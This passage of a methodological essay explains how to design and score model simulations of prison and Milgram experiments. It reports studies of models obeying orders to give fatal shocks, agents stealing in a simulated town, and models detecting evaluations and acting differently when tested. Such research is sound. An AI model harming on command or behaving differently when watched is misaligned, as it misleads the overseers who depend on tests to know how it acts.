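Retries of this kind can make a mostly unwilling model look obedient. Suppose a model refuses in the wrong format nine times out of ten, and otherwise gives the shock. With up to five attempts, the chance that it gives the shock at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Regenerating out-of-character replies, as Westover did, carries the same risk. Counting the first reply, whatever its format, would avoid the problem.

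Unlike a single guard–prisoner exchange, Milgram's procedure also magnifies small differences between models, because a teacher has to continue 30 times in a row to reach the end. If a model continues with the same probability p at every step, it finishes with probability p³⁰. At p = 0.99 it finishes 74 per cent of the time, and at p = 0.95 only 21 per cent. Real models don't have a constant p, since refusals cluster where the learner protests, but a difference of a few refusals per hundred steps can still make one model look obedient and another defiant.

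The Israeli news site CTech reports that the neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion worked on a further replication with ChatGPT, Gemini and other models. Nearly 80 per cent gave a supposedly fatal shock and later described their own behaviour as immoral. If that result holds up, asking a model playing a guard whether humiliating a prisoner is wrong would be a poor way to predict whether it will do it.

Milgram's teacher has power over the learner but takes orders from the experimenter, so the closest prison equivalent is a guard whose warden urges him to be tough. These experiments suggest that many models would go along with such a warden for a long time, but they don't show how a model uses power when nobody tells it to be harsh.

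### Agents given grinding work

A 2026 study suggests that models can protest, as people in weak positions sometimes do. In *Does Overwork Make Agents Marxist?*, the political economist Andrew Hall of Stanford University and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen had models summarise documents. Some agents received friendly feedback and quick approval. Others went through five or six rounds of revision and were told only that their work did not yet fully meet the criteria, according to the Greek news site LiFO. In some conditions, the researchers also threatened to shut down and replace the agents, according to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Grueling Tasks Push AI Agents to Use Labor-Rights Language*.

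In 3,680 sessions with models including Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the agents under pressure shifted by 2 to 5 per cent towards views that questioned the system or favoured workers. One Claude agent wrote that without a collective voice, "merit" becomes whatever management says it is. A shift of a few per cent means that most of what the agents said about politics stayed the same, but some of the coverage makes the effect sound much larger. The magazine report *Overworked AI agents turn Marxist*, for example, describes agents that "consistently adopt Marxist language and viewpoints". A commentary with nearly the same title, The American Minvra's *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist* (2026), objects with some justification that the press turned a narrow simulation into a claim about exploitation and class consciousness.

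Hall and colleagues attribute the rhetoric to role-playing learned from human texts and have been testing whether it still appears under stricter controls. Their explanation fits Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play, since a transcript full of arbitrary rejections resembles many stories about bad employers.

An agent in this experiment is in some ways like a prisoner who keeps asking for yard time and is refused without a reason. The study therefore gives some grounds to expect that a model playing a prisoner would question the guards' legitimacy, even if its prompt does not call it rebellious. But the reported shift is in what the agents said, and the accounts do not describe them refusing to work. A prisoner could also denounce the rules and still stand up for every count. Scoring such a reply on a single scale from submissive to defiant would miss either the protest or the compliance.

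LiFO reports that the agents also passed their views on to later agents through the working notes they left in "skill" files. A prison simulation that summarises each day for the next could pass on attitudes in the same way. If a guard's notes describe a prisoner as a troublemaker, the next day's guard starts from that description.

### Why models play villains badly

If models are poor at playing cruel characters, one might expect model guards to be mild. The evidence on villains does not support that inference, although it starts from a real weakness. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model marked each inconsistency with the character on a scale of 1 to 5. The score for a performance was

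S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ the largest single deduction and T the number of turns the character spoke, which gives a small allowance for longer performances. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between the flawed and the egoistic characters, so the models had already run into difficulty with selfishness, well short of outright malice.

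Yi and colleagues' more relevant finding for guards is that the models replaced manipulation with crude aggression in many performances. In one scene, a manipulative queen was meant to try to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower, but Claude Opus 4.1, using its extended reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. A guard written this way would be a poor portrayal of a subtle tyrant, but a toxicity classifier would probably rate it as more hostile than a faithful portrayal.

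Yi and colleagues attribute the models' difficulty with playing villains to safety training, noting that the Claude models rank lower at playing villains than at general conversation. But they did not compare versions of one model with and without that training, and their ranking only partly fits the explanation. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 came last among the 18 models, below every version of Claude, the family the researchers single out as best known for safety.

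Older work seems to conflict with Yi and colleagues' finding, but the two are compatible because they use different baselines. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT a persona can make its output more toxic, as Vijjini and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. Deshpande and colleagues looked at how far a persona moves a model from its ordinary behaviour, while Yi and colleagues measured how close it comes to a particular character. A model told to play a sadist can therefore become much ruder than usual without playing the part convincingly.

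Both studies concern personas, so they are most relevant to the abusive guard in Campedelli and colleagues' experiment. A model told only that it is a guard need not play an egoist or a villain. The "tough but fair" guard that Haney and colleagues described is closer to Yi and colleagues' flawed but good characters, whom models play almost as well as they play paragons.

### What carries over to guards and prisoners

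The findings on the weaker role apply best to simulated prisons. Across six models and 14 pairs of jobs, models complied slightly more with higher-ranked partners, and the effect doesn't seem specific to schools or courts. It is reasonable to expect a model playing a prisoner to give way somewhat more to a guard than the guard does to the prisoner, even if the prompt describes neither as submissive. The size of the gap will probably differ, because a guard can punish a prisoner by canceling yard time, while the principal in the status study had a title but no stated means of punishing anyone.

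The study provides almost no evidence about punitive behaviour, because the researchers measured what superiors obtained from subordinates, not whether superiors threatened or humiliated them. Milgram's teachers did inflict harm, but on someone else's instructions. To support the claim about guards, an experiment would have to give a model discretion over penalties and test whether it uses them more harshly than it would in a neutral role. None of these experiments does this.

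Compliance often differs more between models than between roles. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 8.1 per cent of harmful requests from a subordinate, while GPT-5 complied with 7.4 per cent of those from a superior.

A model's behaviour in one kind of role is also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. DeepSeek-V3 was the second-worst of 18 models at playing villains, and a version of GPT-4o ranked eighth, yet DeepSeek-V3's teachers went further with the shocks than GPT-4o's. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can be unconvincing as a villain and still obey when told to hurt someone.

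Emergence World, a simulation by the startup Emergence AI, shows how easy it is to read too much into such differences. The company put ten agents in each of several virtual towns and let them compete for energy for about two weeks. In most towns, a single model ran all the agents. SAN reports no crimes in Claude's town, 683 in 15 days in Gemini's, where crime was still rising at the end, and 183 in Grok's, which collapsed after four days. Gemini's total is by far the highest, but its town and Grok's both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Each model had only one town to itself, and the agents in it influenced one another, so a second run might have gone quite differently. In the town that mixed the models, Claude agents also began to steal once others did. Experiments with a single guard would miss this kind of influence.

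## Writing the roles and the control conditions

Neither of the prison studies includes a condition in which the same model holds the same powers outside a prison, so we don't yet know how much of a model guard's harshness comes from being a guard. Running the missing conditions takes little effort. Most of the work is in wording the prompts, because their writer can encourage harshness without noticing. The easiest way to avoid this is to start with a nearly empty role prompt and add or change one part at a time.

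### A role prompt with little in it

A usable guard prompt can be four sentences long: "You work as a guard in a prison. Twelve prisoners live on your corridor and will stay for two weeks. You may remind a prisoner of a rule, write a note in the log, cancel his hour in the yard or move him to another cell. Reply only with what you say to him." Both a kind guard and a cruel guard could follow this prompt. It lists the guard's powers because a model would otherwise probably guess them from prison stories. A control role, such as a supervisor in some other building, would then start with different powers. The list should run from mild to severe, since a list of only penalties would suggest that the guard is expected to use them.

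Experimenters often order the model to stay in character, as Westover did, because a guard who keeps mentioning that he is software is hard to score as a guard. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 27B was playing a judge and introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that emulates a judge. But the order also makes relenting or declining to continue look like a failure to play the role if the model has taken "guard" to mean a stern guard. Rules about format, such as speaking in the first person and only to the prisoner, prevent some of the same trouble without pushing the model towards sternness. An experimenter who still needs the order should put it in every condition, including the controls, and run some conversations without it.

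A goal such as "maintain order" encourages the guard to impose penalties, because the guard's success then depends on the prisoner's obedience. A guard told to "finish the count and hand the log to the next shift" can succeed while being lenient. Researchers can then test "maintain order" as a separate condition, in the prison and in other settings, to measure how much harshness it adds.

Trait descriptions can mask the effects of everything else. Bose tested whether models return favours by having another party make a costly request, sometimes after doing the model a favour. With the agreeable persona from Bose's conformity experiment, the model agreed every time. With a disagreeable persona, described as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing, it almost never did. The favour made no difference in either case because the persona already determined the answer. Describing a guard as someone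 who "believes in firm punishment" creates the same problem, since the description leaves little behaviour for the role itself to change.

A scripted provocation also works as an instruction when it includes a motive. "He is deliberately slow to stand, and smirks" implies that the prisoner deserves a response, while "He stands up eleven seconds after the others" describes only visible behavior and leaves the guard to decide what it means. The difference probably matters more for a model than for a person who is physically there. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) warns that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, and in a three-sentence scene the smirk may be most of the information the model has about the prisoner. Some scenes should contain no provocation, to show how the guard treats someone who has done nothing.

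### The controls

Each control below changes one part of the experiment and tests a different rival explanation for a harsh guard.

| Control | What changes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hostel supervisor and guest | The setting and the job titles | Any job with these powers would produce the same harshness |
| No persona | The trait description disappears | The character was harsh, whatever the role |
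| Roles swapped on identical events | Which party the model plays | Guards and prisoners faced different stories |
| Paraphrased prompts | The wording, with the meaning kept | One phrase happened to trigger harsh replies |
| Humane, neutral and tough briefings | A short passage from the person in charge | The guard was following coaching |

The hostel is the most informative control and the hardest to write. A human volunteer is the same person whether the experimenter sends him to a mock prison or a mock hostel. Simulated people and their surroundings exist only because of the prompt, as *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* points out, so changing one word can change much else about them. Replacing "guest" with "prisoner", for example, suggests that the person has done something wrong and can't leave, rather than that he has paid and is free to go. If the model treats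 the prisoner more harshly, the implied crime may be the cause.

One remedy is to state the missing facts in both prompts, for example that the residents are there for two weeks under a quarantine order and nobody is accused of anything. This removes some of the difference between the settings, but the added details may influence the model too much. Running a short and a detailed version of each prompt would show how much the details change the results. If the guard is much harsher than the supervisor in the short version but barely harsher in the detailed one, most of the gap came from assumptions about who ends up in prison.

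Removing the persona can change which conversations produce usable data. In another of Bose's experiments, the model had to divide points between members of two groups, and it sometimes refused. When the prompt used the original group names and told the model which study it was in, the model refused 23.8 per cent of the time with no persona, 2.5 per cent with the agreeable persona and 1.9 per cent with the disagreeable one. A guard without a persona might also refuse more often. Discarding the refusals would then leave only the more compliant guards in that condition, so each condition needs its own count of refusals.

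Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a finer version of this control in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 books and scripts partway through, had six models play the characters from that point, and picked out 3,846 moments at which a character made a choice with consequences. They then generated each choice again without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. Another model labelled each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross (using force, threats, theft or deception). In three cases out of four, the action generated without the persona was already within the range the persona allowed. The persona changed the outcome in fewer than one choice in five. Where the two differed, the model without the persona was usually more cautious, holding back where the character would have pressed on.

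The same method would work for a simulated prison. At each point where the guard could punish someone, the experimenter copies the transcript, deletes the line that assigns the role, keeps the facts and generates the reply again. They should repeat this several times at each point, because replies to the same prompt can differ. The results also suggest caution in interpreting mild guards. If models hold back even when a character calls for pressure, a guard's mildness may reflect the model's general caution rather than what it associates with guards.

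Bose's personas completely controlled the outcome, while those of Zhang and colleagues seldom changed it. These results are compatible because Bose's persona descriptions came close to stating the behaviour that the experiment measured, whereas a character from a novel has a past, friends and opinions that rarely dictate a particular choice. A prompt can therefore probably include a guard's age or home town without distorting the results, but not his views on discipline.

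To swap the roles, an experimenter needs a single account of events that works for both: "At seven the guard asked everyone to stand by the doors. The man in cell 3 stood up eleven seconds after the others and said he had slept badly." The model reads this once as the guard and once as the man in cell 3. Using the same account would prevent the problem in Westover's scripts, which made the slow prisoner defiant in the guard's version and nearly blameless in his own. The control works best with fixed transcripts, because in a live conversation the events are identical only at the start. When two different models talk to each other, they should also swap roles. Otherwise, if a rude model always plays the guard, its rudeness will look like an effect of the role.

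### Why one wording is not enough

Testing several paraphrases of a prompt may matter more than running more conversations. Bose describes a 2026 study by Pagliaro of eleven cognitive biases in eight models, which separated ordinary sampling error from the uncertainty due to the prompt's wording. For most of the biases, wording contributed more uncertainty than sampling error, and many effects that looked clear failed a stricter test across wordings.

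The reason is easy to see in a formula. Suppose an experimenter writes k versions of the guard prompt and runs each one n times. The variance of the overall average is

σ_w² / k + σ_r² / (kn)

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Take invented values of 0.8 and 1.5 on a ten-point scale. With one wording and 400 runs, the standard error is about 0.80, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. With ten wordings and 40 runs each, it is about 0.26 for the same number of conversations. No number of extra runs would bring the single-wording experiment below 0.8. An analysis that ignores wording would nevertheless report a standard error of 0.075 for it, which describes how well the experimenter knows the effect of one particular prompt.

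The reworded versions have to keep the same meaning. "Officer" may be a paraphrase of "guard", but "jailer" brings in a harsher stereotype. Having several people rate how stern each version sounds before testing it on any model would catch the worst cases.

### Three briefings

The dispute over the Stanford guards is largely about whether the staff coached them to be tough. A model study can test coaching directly by adding a message from the person in charge before the first count. In one version, this person asks the guard to treat the prisoners with consideration. In another, they explain the shift timetable, and in a third, they ask the guard to be tough. All three messages should be the same length and come from the same speaker, so that only the content varies.

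Campedelli and colleagues' abusive, respectful and blank guards are the closest existing comparison, but their study varied the guard's own personality. The Stanford guards resembled men whose superior wanted them to be merciless, not men who were already merciless. The briefing should therefore not specify the guard's personality.

A useful measure is where the neutral guard falls between the humane and tough guards. If H, N and T are the average harshness under the humane, neutral and tough briefings, then (N − H) / (T − H) is 0 when the neutral guard is as harsh as the humane one and 1 when he is as harsh as the tough one. A score near 1 would mean that the role alone produces about as much harshness as the tough briefing. On the toxicity figures from Campedelli and colleagues, the blank pair would score about 0.16, but this is only a rough guide because the blank guard also faced a different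 kind of prisoner.

Researchers should also use the three briefings in the hostel setting. With 40 conversations for each combination of two settings, three briefings and ten wordings, the full design needs 2,400 conversations, the same number as in the final version of Campedelli and colleagues' study.

### A worked subtraction

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the same model plays every part, no part has a persona, the briefing is neutral, and human raters score each reply from 0 (kind) to 10 (cruel).

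| | Party with power | Party without power | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Guard 5.2 | Prisoner 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Hostel | Supervisor 3.6 | Guest 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Prison minus hostel | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A study with only the top row would report a role effect of 3.1. But a hostel supervisor is also harsher than a guest, by 1.7, and that part of the gap comes from having power over someone, or from a scale on which only one party can hand out penalties. The calculation is

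(5.2 − 2.1) − (3.6 − 1.9) = 3.1 − 1.7 = 1.4

and 1.4 is what remains as the effect of the prison role. More than half of the original gap has gone.

The subtraction can also hide an effect. Had the prisoners scored 3.5 instead of 2.1, the prison difference would have been 1.7 and the result zero, even with equally harsh guards, because the prison setting would have made both parties ruder. This could easily happen with models, since prison fiction contains many rude prisoners. Experimenters should publish all four averages, along with the direct comparison of guard and supervisor (1.6 here).

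The remainder is less certain than any of the four averages used to calculate it. If each average has a standard error of 0.2 and the four are independent, the standard error of the remainder is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.2. The parties in one conversation influence each other, so it is better to calculate the difference within each conversation first and then average those differences.

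Suppose the tough briefing raises the guard's score from 5.2 to 7.8 and the supervisor's from 3.6 to 6.2. This coaching would add 2.6 points in either building, while moving from the hostel to the prison would add 1.6. The prison would have an effect, but coaching would have a larger one, which is close to what a moderate critic of the Stanford study would expect of people.

### Models that know the experiment

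Even a clean remainder of 1.4 could come from the Stanford story, which models very likely know from their training text.

Bose's results show how large such an effect can be. Each experiment ran with and without a sentence naming the study, and with either the textbook materials or invented ones. For Asch's conformity experiment, which asks people to compare the lengths of lines, the invented version used strings of symbols instead. These are the percentages of trials in which a model with no persona followed the group:

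| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Naming the study in the prompt accounted for the whole conformity effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model sometimes wrote the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. It also conformed more often than people, who do so in about 37 per cent of such trials. This looks more like imitation of the famous result than a response to social pressure. Another possibility is that the prompt called the study a "conformity" experiment, and the model may have treated that word as an instruction to conform.

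The two Llama models hardly reacted to the name, which fits Campedelli and colleagues' finding that mentioning the Stanford study made little difference in a group of models that included Llama3. But a model may also recognise an experiment without being told its name. A guard, a numbered prisoner and a morning count might be as strong a cue as the word "Stanford", though Bose has not yet tested whether the structure of a task is enough.

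With an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B showed 46.2 per cent conformity when the study was named, which could pass for a replication of the human result. When symbols replaced the lines, the figure fell to 3.8 per cent. A prison study that uses only Stanford-like scenes could not detect such a drop.

New materials do not always remove the effect. Bose also ran the framing experiment, in which people tend to prefer a safe option when they read about gains and a gamble when they read about losses. When the prompt named the study, the gap between the two framings was 62 percentage points with the textbook story and 79 with an invented one. When the prompt did not name the study, there was almost no gap. The model may have learned the general pattern of such experiments and applied it to new content, though Bose used only one story of each kind. Similarly, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter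 Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in a general knowledge test dealt with word-for-word memory, but only new material could expose looser memory.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, asked models to name published studies from their instructions and materials, with identifying details removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Coming closer to the right title was not significantly correlated with matching the human data better (correlations were between 0.10 and 0.12). This is weak evidence that models do not rely on recognizing the study when they match human results in ordinary laboratory studies of reasoning. It is weaker still for the Stanford prison experiment, because the result is the best-known part of that study.

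### Models that know they are being tested

A model can fail to identify the study and still notice that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83, but it used different transcripts, so comparing the two results can't show whether models have improved.

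Some models write, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where this happened rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of a safety test. A model that doesn't write this may still distinguish tests from real prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a signal in every one that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Larger models also detect tests better, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), so switching to a stronger model is likely to make the problem worse.

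*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) compares this awareness to demand characteristics in human experiments. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. A model may play a gentler guard if it suspects a safety test, or a crueller one if it takes the scene for harmless fiction. Bose cites research in which models refused more when they believed they were being audited and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the situation as unreal. Few companies will use a chatbot as a prison guard, so a guard scene will nearly always look like a test or a story. Realistic refund requests would be a better test of models that decide refunds.

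### Checking for recall

The simplest check is to ask the model which study the scene comes from. Wu and colleagues' prompt is a good template. They ask for the title, authors, year and a confidence between 0 and 1, and tell the model to give a hesitant guess instead of refusing. It is better to ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking partway through would introduce into the transcript the idea that the scene comes from a study.

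Asking can also create the suspicion it is meant to measure. If the question contains the word "study", a model may answer "Stanford" for any scene with a locked door. Li and colleagues deal with a similar problem by comparing answers about tests with answers about real conversations, so that a general tendency to say yes largely cancels out. The hostel scenes can provide a similar comparison here. If the model names Stanford for 70 per cent of prison scenes and 5 per cent of hostel scenes, it is responding to the prison setting. Asking in several ways is also wise, because Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another.

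Another check is to ask a fresh copy of the model to predict what most guards would do in the scene and what the researchers expect to find. If the model predicts cruelty but plays a mild guard, it is not simply acting out the expected result. If it predicts cruelty and plays a harsh guard, the check cannot show whether the role caused the harshness or the model was acting out the expected result.

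The strongest check is to change the scene in steps and record where the harshness decreases. The first version has all the details of the Stanford prison experiment, including numbered smocks, mirrored sunglasses and a prisoner count. The second is an ordinary prison where the men have names and nobody mentions research. The third is the hostel. The fourth uses a job the experimenter has invented, so the model's training data contains no famous study of it. For instance, on a barge locked in sea ice, "keelers" allot heater time and radio calls to "berthers", who can't leave before spring.

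A large drop in harshness between the first and second versions suggests that the Stanford story caused it. A drop between the second and third suggests that the cause was the prison setting in general, and any harshness that remains in the barge version must come from the guards' powers. A mild keeler does not count against role conformity, because nobody has any expectations about keelers. The hostel supervisor is a better test, because people do have expectations about supervisors, and there is no well-known experiment from which a model could have learned how they turn out.

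*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* recommends telling the model how the experiment works, which is nearly the opposite approach. It argues that without this information the prompt is ambiguous and the model fills the gaps by guessing. That is a real problem, but with a study this famous, explaining the experiment looks worse, given how one sentence affected gpt-oss-120B. An experimenter can remove most of the ambiguity by stating the facts of the scene without revealing the experiment's purpose. If a few conversations do name a study, some should name the BBC prison study, whose guards were not cruel. If the model becomes milder when it reads that name and harsher when it reads "Stanford", it is reproducing what it has learned from the literature about each study.

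Harsh guards are weak evidence that a model has a general tendency to conform to roles, because a model that merely repeats the Stanford story could produce them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both kinds of model would produce harsh guards 90 per cent of the time. Seeing harsh guards then leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged (0.9 / 0.9 = 1). Now suppose that a model with the general tendency would also produce harsh hostel supervisors 90 per cent of the time, but a model repeating the story would do so only 20 per cent of the time. Seeing harsh supervisors then multiplies the odds in favour of a general tendency by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The less famous hostel scene is therefore more informative, even though it looks less like the Stanford experiment.

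### If role-play is all a model does

This search for a role effect separate from recitation faces a more basic objection. Shanahan and colleagues liken a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. On that view, words such as "belief" and "cruelty" describe the character without implying that the program has beliefs or is cruel. It would then be a mistake to ask whether a model guard is really harsh or only playing a harsh guard, because the model can only play characters. Removing the guard prompt would not solve the problem, since the model would then be playing a helpful assistant.

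We can ask how the role changed a guard in the Stanford prison experiment because he had a character before he put on the uniform. The same question doesn't make sense for a simulated guard, which has no earlier life for the role to change.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that the assistant differs from the other characters a model can play, because the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot gives the assistant a distinct place in the model's internal activity. A model set up as the assistant at first assigns low probability to text written in another role, but the probability rises as more of that text accumulates. Gemma's judge introduced himself as an AI, which seems to be the assistant showing through. The assistant is therefore a natural baseline for measuring other roles, but it is still a character, and finding it does not reveal what the model is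 like when it plays no character.

Most of the original question still makes sense without any such self. The role effect can be defined as the average harshness of a model's replies given the guard text and certain events, minus the average given the control text and the same events. This definition doesn't depend on any view of role-play. Zhang and colleagues also separate the persona's contribution from the model's. They treat the probability of an action as proportional to how strongly the persona calls for it multiplied by how readily the model produces it under any persona. A company choosing between two models with the same guard prompt would want to know whether they differ in the second factor.

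The claim that a role corrupts the model does not hold, at least in the sense in which people say the Stanford prison corrupted its guards. The closest testable claim is that a role still affects the model's behavior after the role ends. After twelve harsh exchanges as a guard, the model could be told that it is now a hostel supervisor dealing with a new guest. If it treats the guest worse than a model given only the supervisor role does, the guard's manner has carried over. Deleting the guard transcript should remove the difference completely.

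## Scoring punitive and submissive behaviour

A role effect is a difference between average scores, so it depends on how the experimenter scores the replies. Researchers can run the replies through a toxicity classifier, have people or another language model rate them, or have the model playing the guard choose from a list of penalties. The same conversations can show a large role effect under one method and none under another.

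### Rude guards and strict guards

A guard can be harsh in how he speaks, in what he does to the prisoner, or in both. These invented replies separate the two:

| | Yard time unchanged | Yard time withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | "Morning. Yard's at two, as usual." | "Thank you for waiting. I've taken you off the yard list until Friday." |
| Insulting | "Move, you useless idiot. Yard's at two, as usual." | "You useless idiot. No yard until Friday." |

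A toxicity classifier is a program trained to estimate how offensive a text is. It would probably score both insulting replies high and both civil ones low, even though only the replies in the right-hand column take away the prisoner's yard time. Insults can humiliate, so they belong in a measure of punitive behaviour. But if the guard role made a model stricter without making it ruder, the classifier would not detect the change.

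Classifiers have missed this kind of harm in practice. Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *They are uncultured*, had eight models continue conversations in which two colleagues discuss a job applicant of another race or caste. In one of the 1,920 conversations, a colleague remarks that "our team is mostly White, and he might have trouble communicating with them". The remark argues for denying someone a job without using an insult. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-detection service from Google's Jigsaw unit, and similar tools struggled to detect such harms.

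*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the fact that the service scores a sentence or short text without its context. For example, a reader who doesn't know what happened in cell 2 can't tell that "Remember what happened in cell 2" is a threat.

The scores are also hard to interpret. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a Perspective score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* disputes such readings because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 0.7 is the correct probability for such a dataset, but only 5 per cent of the messages in a prison study are toxic. Multiplying the odds of 0.7 / 0.3 by 0.05 / 0.95 to correct for this lowers the probability to about 11 per cent. A threshold that works on one set of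 conversations can therefore produce mostly false alarms on another. Campedelli and colleagues, who used other classifiers, guarded against a poor choice of threshold by analysing each conversation's average score as well as its share of messages above 0.5.

Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, readers will be able to check a study that used it only if the study published the models' replies, which anyone can score again with another tool.

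### What to score in each role

Guards need at least two scores, one for penalties and one for demeaning language. A simple penalty scale runs from 0 (none) through 1 (a reminder of the rule) and 2 (a threat) to 3 (a penalty imposed). The language scale can run from 0 (civil) through 1 (condescending) to 2 (an insult or humiliation). Adding the two scores, or putting both behaviours on a single scale as Westover did, makes it impossible to distinguish a guard who punishes prisoners politely from one who insults them but imposes no penalties.

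Submission has more parts, and they often diverge. In these invented replies, a guard has ordered the prisoner to stand, and the prisoner wants a second blanket:

| Prisoner's reply | Obeys | Deferential tone | Request | Open resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands. "Yes, sir. Sorry, sir." | Yes | Yes | Not made | No |
| Stands. "I'm up. This count is a joke, and I still need that blanket." | Yes | No | Made | Yes |
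| Stays on the bunk. "I'm so sorry, sir, I can't get up. Could I please have a blanket?" | No | Yes | Made | No |

The last two prisoners might receive the same middling score on a single scale of submission, but for opposite reasons. Westover's coders labelled each reply as either defiance or compliance, and counted it as compliant if the prisoner obeyed or accepted the guard's authority. The second prisoner obeys but rejects that authority, so coders could reasonably disagree about him.

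A prisoner's request for a blanket needs its own categories because there are several reasons a prisoner might not be asking. He may have already received the blanket, given up after a refusal, or never asked. Only giving up clearly counts as abandoning the goal. A prisoner who never asks may have been intimidated, or the model may have lost track of the blanket, and a scorer can't tell which from one reply.

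These scales don't allow a direct comparison of guards with prisoners, because they include acts that only one role can perform, such as cancelling yard time. That comparison needs an outcome that both roles can produce, such as insults, which the judges who scored the Stanford videotapes counted for both groups. Concessions would also work. For example, the guard wants the prisoner to change bunks, the prisoner wants a blanket, and the coder records who gives way. A toxicity score can be used for both roles too, provided the experimenter describes the result as a difference in rudeness. Comparing a guard with a hostel supervisor is easier, because both have the same powers, so the whole guard scale applies.

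### Penalties chosen from a list

An experimenter can avoid much of this interpretation by having the guard make a decision at the end of each scene. The guard writes what he says to the prisoner, then logs the days of isolation (0, 1, 3 or 7), the yard hours removed (0, 1 or 2) and whether he granted the request. With the log, nobody has to judge whether a promise to ask the supervisor counts as a yes, which Campedelli and colleagues' annotators had to do.

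The options listed on a response form can influence which one a model chooses. Listing three lengths of isolation makes isolation look like a normal response to a prisoner who is slow to obey, and a model may choose a middle option because it looks moderate. Putting zero isolation first and adding a box for "other action" reduces the problem. Running some scenes without the form would show whether guards threaten isolation when nobody has mentioned it.

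The experimenter should also report how often guards chose each option, because an average can obscure a rare and serious failure. If one guard in ten imposes seven days of isolation and the rest impose none, the average is the same as if all ten had imposed 0.7 days. The spoken reply still needs a score, because the form doesn't record cruelty that carries no penalty. A guard can call the prisoner worthless and then log zero days of isolation.

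### How far two coders agree

People who rate replies will disagree about some of them, and a percentage of agreement exaggerates how well they do because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label.

Suppose two coders label 100 guard replies as punitive or not. Ana calls 25 of them punitive, and Ben calls the same 25 and 15 others punitive. They agree on 85 replies, so pₒ = 0.85. If they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "punitive" for 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 of the replies and "not punitive" for 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, so pₑ = 0.55. Then

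κ = (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

Ana and Ben achieved two-thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance, which falls in the range commonly called "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). Ben is stricter in all 15 disagreements, so they probably disagree about a rule, such as whether a warning counts as punitive. Settling that rule might remove most of the disagreements.

Kappa falls when one label is rare. If two coders each called only 10 per cent of replies punitive and agreed on 85 per cent of all replies, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa only 0.17. A study of mostly mild guards can therefore have a low kappa despite high raw agreement. The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the data, because the coders would agree on few of the punitive replies. The remedy is to include enough harsh replies in the sample that both coders rate.

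On a scale from 0 to 10, ordinary kappa treats scores of 6 and 7 as the same degree of disagreement as scores of 0 and 10. Weighted kappa, or the version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales, counts close scores as partial agreement. Westover reports Cohen's kappa for such a scale without mentioning weights.

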